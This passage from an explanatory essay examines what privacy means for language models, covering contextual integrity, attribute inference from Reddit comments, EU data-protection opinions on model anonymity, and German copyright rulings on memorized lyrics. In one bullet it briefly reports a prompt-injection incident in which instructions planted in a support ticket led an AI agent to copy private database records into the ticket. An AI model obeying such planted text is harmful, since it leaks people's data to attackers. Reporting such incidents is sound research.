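Only the last row of the table protects the number fully, and Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, argue that nobody can achieve this for most private text. In their main example, Alice texts Bob about her divorce, and Bob asks about custody of her children and later mentions the divorce to Charlie. Deleting Alice's messages leaves Bob's question, which implies the divorce, and deleting the whole conversation still leaves Bob's message to Charlie. Software can search for phone numbers (though it may miss one spelled out in words), but no search pattern covers every sentence that implies a divorce.

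The person at risk may not have written any of the training data. In the Enron emails, Brown and colleagues found a message in which an employee gives a colleague the social security number of his wife, who did not work at Enron, to set up insurance. User-level protection for Enron's staff would cover the number only if it appeared in her husband's emails and no one else's.

A secret can still be sensitive when many people share it. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about shell companies, for a year before publishing. Their emails would have been just as sensitive if only three people had written them, but the guarantee of differential privacy weakens with every additional author. Brown and colleagues would ideally want a guarantee for each secret rather than each user. Someone would then have to decide where each secret begins and ends, which differential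 privacy was meant to avoid.

### Privacy as information in its proper setting

Brown and colleagues base their own standard on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that information stays private as long as it moves in ways that fit the setting in which people shared it. The theory describes each movement by five features: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. A patient who describes a symptom to a doctor expects the doctor to use it for treatment. If the same words reach an insurer, the patient's privacy is violated, even though only the recipient and the terms have changed.

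On this view, a model violates privacy by revealing information to the wrong person, not by storing it. People also remember secrets, and respect them by judging whom to tell. Suppose the hospital's language model prints a patient's note once for the doctor treating her and once for an insurer. An extraction test would count both as successes, but only the second violates her privacy. A violation can also occur before anyone trains a model. Brown and colleagues cite a crisis helpline that shared people's text messages with a company building customer-service software, and argue that sharing any of those messages was a breach.

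Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people intended for the public, which is a stricter standard than text that anyone can find online. A programmer who puts a phone number on the code-sharing site GitHub has published it, but meant it for people with questions about the code. Asking for consent would not solve the problem, because Alice and Bob both know Alice's secret and either could give it away. They admit that separating public-intended text from the rest is difficult, and doing so seems to require the same judgments about context that they say software can't make.

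### People outside the training data

Even a model trained only on encyclopedias could help someone invade a stranger's privacy. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an anonymous commenter who complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the commenter lived in Melbourne, where drivers use this manoeuvre. The inference required the comment and general knowledge about traffic, but no training data about the commenter.

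Staab and colleagues tested nine models on 520 Reddit profiles, asking for eight traits such as age, income and location. GPT-4 did best, and its first guess was right in 85.5% of cases. After a commercial tool removed every place name it could detect, GPT-4 still got location right 55% of the time, down from about 86%. The researchers also checked whether the models had memorized the comments, and found only a few common web addresses and quotations.

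The 85.5% is how often GPT-4 agreed with a careful human reader. The researchers did not know the users' real traits, so they labelled the profiles by reading the comments, sometimes with the help of a search engine, and kept only labels of which they were fairly certain. That left 1,066 of a possible 4,160 labels, which means the figure covers only the traits such a reader could work out, about a quarter of the total. But GPT-4 did the work at about a hundredth of the cost, so someone could use it to profile thousands of people who would never have been worth a human investigator's time.

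The Melbourne commenter would score zero on both kinds of measurement, because removing the comments from the training data, if they were ever there, would not change the inference. Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues would accept that result, because they do not consider a conclusion drawn from general patterns, as in the smoking study, to be a privacy violation. Under contextual integrity, it would be a violation if the commenter's remarks about traffic ended up in a profile for a stalker.

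Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, extend the point to whole systems. They list five ways in which language models expose people, and only the first involves repeating training data:

- A model repeats personal information from its training data.
- A provider exposes users' chats. More than 370,000 conversations with the chatbot Grok became searchable online after users pressed a "share" button.
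- An AI agent passes on data that it can access. In one incident, an attacker planted instructions in a support ticket, and an agent with access to the company's database copied private data into the ticket.
- A model infers traits from someone's text, as in the Melbourne case.
- A model collects scattered public facts. ChatGPT's research tool found the name of a person's cat in a hidden part of a web page, and such names are common answers to password-recovery questions.

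They also classified 1,322 research papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025. About 48% dealt with the first type of exposure and 44% with the second, mostly through methods for training or running models without pooling everyone's data. The other three types made up the remaining 8%. These counts show where researchers have put their effort, but not which type harms the most people.

Mireshghallah and Li go further and call word-for-word repetition of pretraining data "overrated" as a threat, especially for data that appeared fewer than four times. They consider fine-tuning a real risk, which fits the high extraction rates that Noor and colleagues found for repeated values. Their claim about pretraining is hard to apply to a person, because each of the fifty emails might appear only once and so not look risky, even though the phone number appears fifty times. Maricato's extraction of contact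 details from pretraining documents is also some evidence against the claim, though other copies or good guesses may explain part of it.

### What a narrow definition can guarantee

One can accept these objections and still prefer the narrow measures, because a hospital cannot prove that its model meets a standard nobody knows how to compute. Differential privacy gives a proven guarantee that holds for any attacker and any content, so nobody has to decide which facts are sensitive. It also works well when each person is one record, as in a table with one row of blood results per patient. Brown and colleagues accept that training a model with differential privacy is better for an individual user than training it without.

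Researchers have also begun to measure privacy more broadly, by testing whether a model reveals information inappropriately. Mireshghallah and Li cite a 2023 benchmark in which GPT-4 revealed private information inappropriately 39% of the time and ChatGPT 57%. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes a more automated method. A small language model receives a list of facts about a user, a recipient and a task, and sorts the facts into those the task requires and those it would keep private. A language model given a second prompt then judges whether a reply revealed anything inappropriate.

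Such a test can detect a violation that has nothing to do with training data. But its result depends on what the judge considers appropriate, which may vary between families, professions and countries, and it covers only the situations the testers thought of. The broad notion of privacy can therefore be measured roughly, but nobody has a method that guarantees it. These limits are a good reason to keep using the narrow measures, without treating them as equivalent to privacy.

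### When a model counts as anonymous

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable person, no matter who wrote it down, so it would protect the Enron employee's wife as much as the employee. It does not cover anonymous information, which is information that nobody could use to identify the person by means "reasonably likely to be used". Whether the GDPR applies to a trained model itself therefore depends on whether the model is anonymous.

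In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to keep national regulators consistent, set out a test for anonymity in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*. Under this test, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model, and an insignificant likelihood that someone could obtain it through queries, deliberately or by accident.

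Because the test applies to every person, an average AUC near chance is not enough to pass it. Regulators should also consider resistance to membership inference, extraction and reconstruction, steps to reduce overfitting, and the use of differential privacy. The EDPB treats none of these as decisive and gives no numerical threshold. It warns that a successful test against particular attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". The immunotherapy model would probably fail if an outsider could reliably identify its patients, since membership reveals that they had cancer.

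Jebreel and colleagues cite the same part of the GDPR to argue that an attack is disproportionate if it costs as much as training the target model. The EDPB considers cost and time without setting that threshold, and it also considers technological progress and who can access the model. Regulators may therefore expect more testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only hospital staff can use.

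The test covers only people whose data is in the model's training set, so the Melbourne commenter could not use it to show that GPT-4 contains personal data. But the GDPR still applies to personal information that someone enters into an anonymous model.

The Hamburg data protection authority's *Discussion Paper* (HmbBfDI, 2024) had concluded five months earlier that large language models store no personal data. It argues that a model breaks a name such as "Mia Müller" into fragments and keeps only mathematical relationships between them, which do not relate to any particular person. On this view, a patient could demand the deletion of personal data from a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not from the model.

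The authority distinguishes extraction from membership inference, which it regards as evidence of what the developer trained on, not what the model stores. It accepts that attackers have extracted training data from fine-tuned models, but doubts that this proves storage in the legal sense, because a match between output and training data may be a coincidence and the attacks may require disproportionate effort or break the law.

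The point about coincidence is sound, and it is why extraction tests need a guessing baseline. The argument from fragments is weaker, because if a model reliably puts the fragments of a phone number in the right order after its owner's name, it makes little difference that no single fragment identifies anyone. The HmbBfDI also argues that an attacker needs the original training data to check a result, but anyone can check a phone number by calling it.

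The EDPB's opinion holds that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters and that regulators must decide case by case, which is hard to reconcile with the Hamburg position. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI (2025), has since stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model can itself be personal data because it memorizes some of its training data.

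### Song lyrics in a Munich court

The clearest legal ruling on memorization so far comes from a copyright case. GEMA, a German organization that manages music rights, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, and Munich's Regional Court I ruled largely in GEMA's favor on 11 November 2025. The official text is titled *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (roughly, "Unlawful reproduction through memorization of works in and by an AI language model"; LG München I, 2025).

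GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics were, with web search switched off. The answers contained altered versions of the lyrics. According to the headnotes, a court can establish memorization by comparing the original with the output from a simple prompt. Memorized lyrics count as a copy even if nobody can point to a separate file inside the model, because they are fixed in its parameters and a user can make them appear.

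This is an extraction test, but a looser one than the exact matching common in research. The court did not need a membership test because nobody disputed that the lyrics were in the training data. It also did not matter which web page the model had learned them from. OpenAI was liable for the outputs because the prompts were simple questions, but a user who deliberately provokes a copy may be responsible instead.

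The ruling is weak evidence about privacy because popular lyrics appear on many websites, unlike most people's phone numbers. GEMA also claimed a violation of personality rights, which the court rejected, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The decision isn't final. The official text lists an appeal at Munich's Higher Regional Court (6 U 3662/25 e) with no decision date, and a case summary, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, lists the case as pending.

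Taylor Wessing contrasts the ruling with Kadrey v. Meta, a US case in which an expert could get a Llama model to reproduce no more than fifty words and punctuation marks from the plaintiffs' books. The US court used that result to assess harm to the market for the books, without asking whether the model's parameters were themselves a copy.

In July 2026 GEMA won another case in Munich, against the music generator Suno, as n-tv reported in *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026). The court again found that memorization in a model is copying, and compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which stores an imperfect version of the original. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) notes that this finding directly contradicts a UK court's ruling in Getty's case against the image generator company Stability AI.
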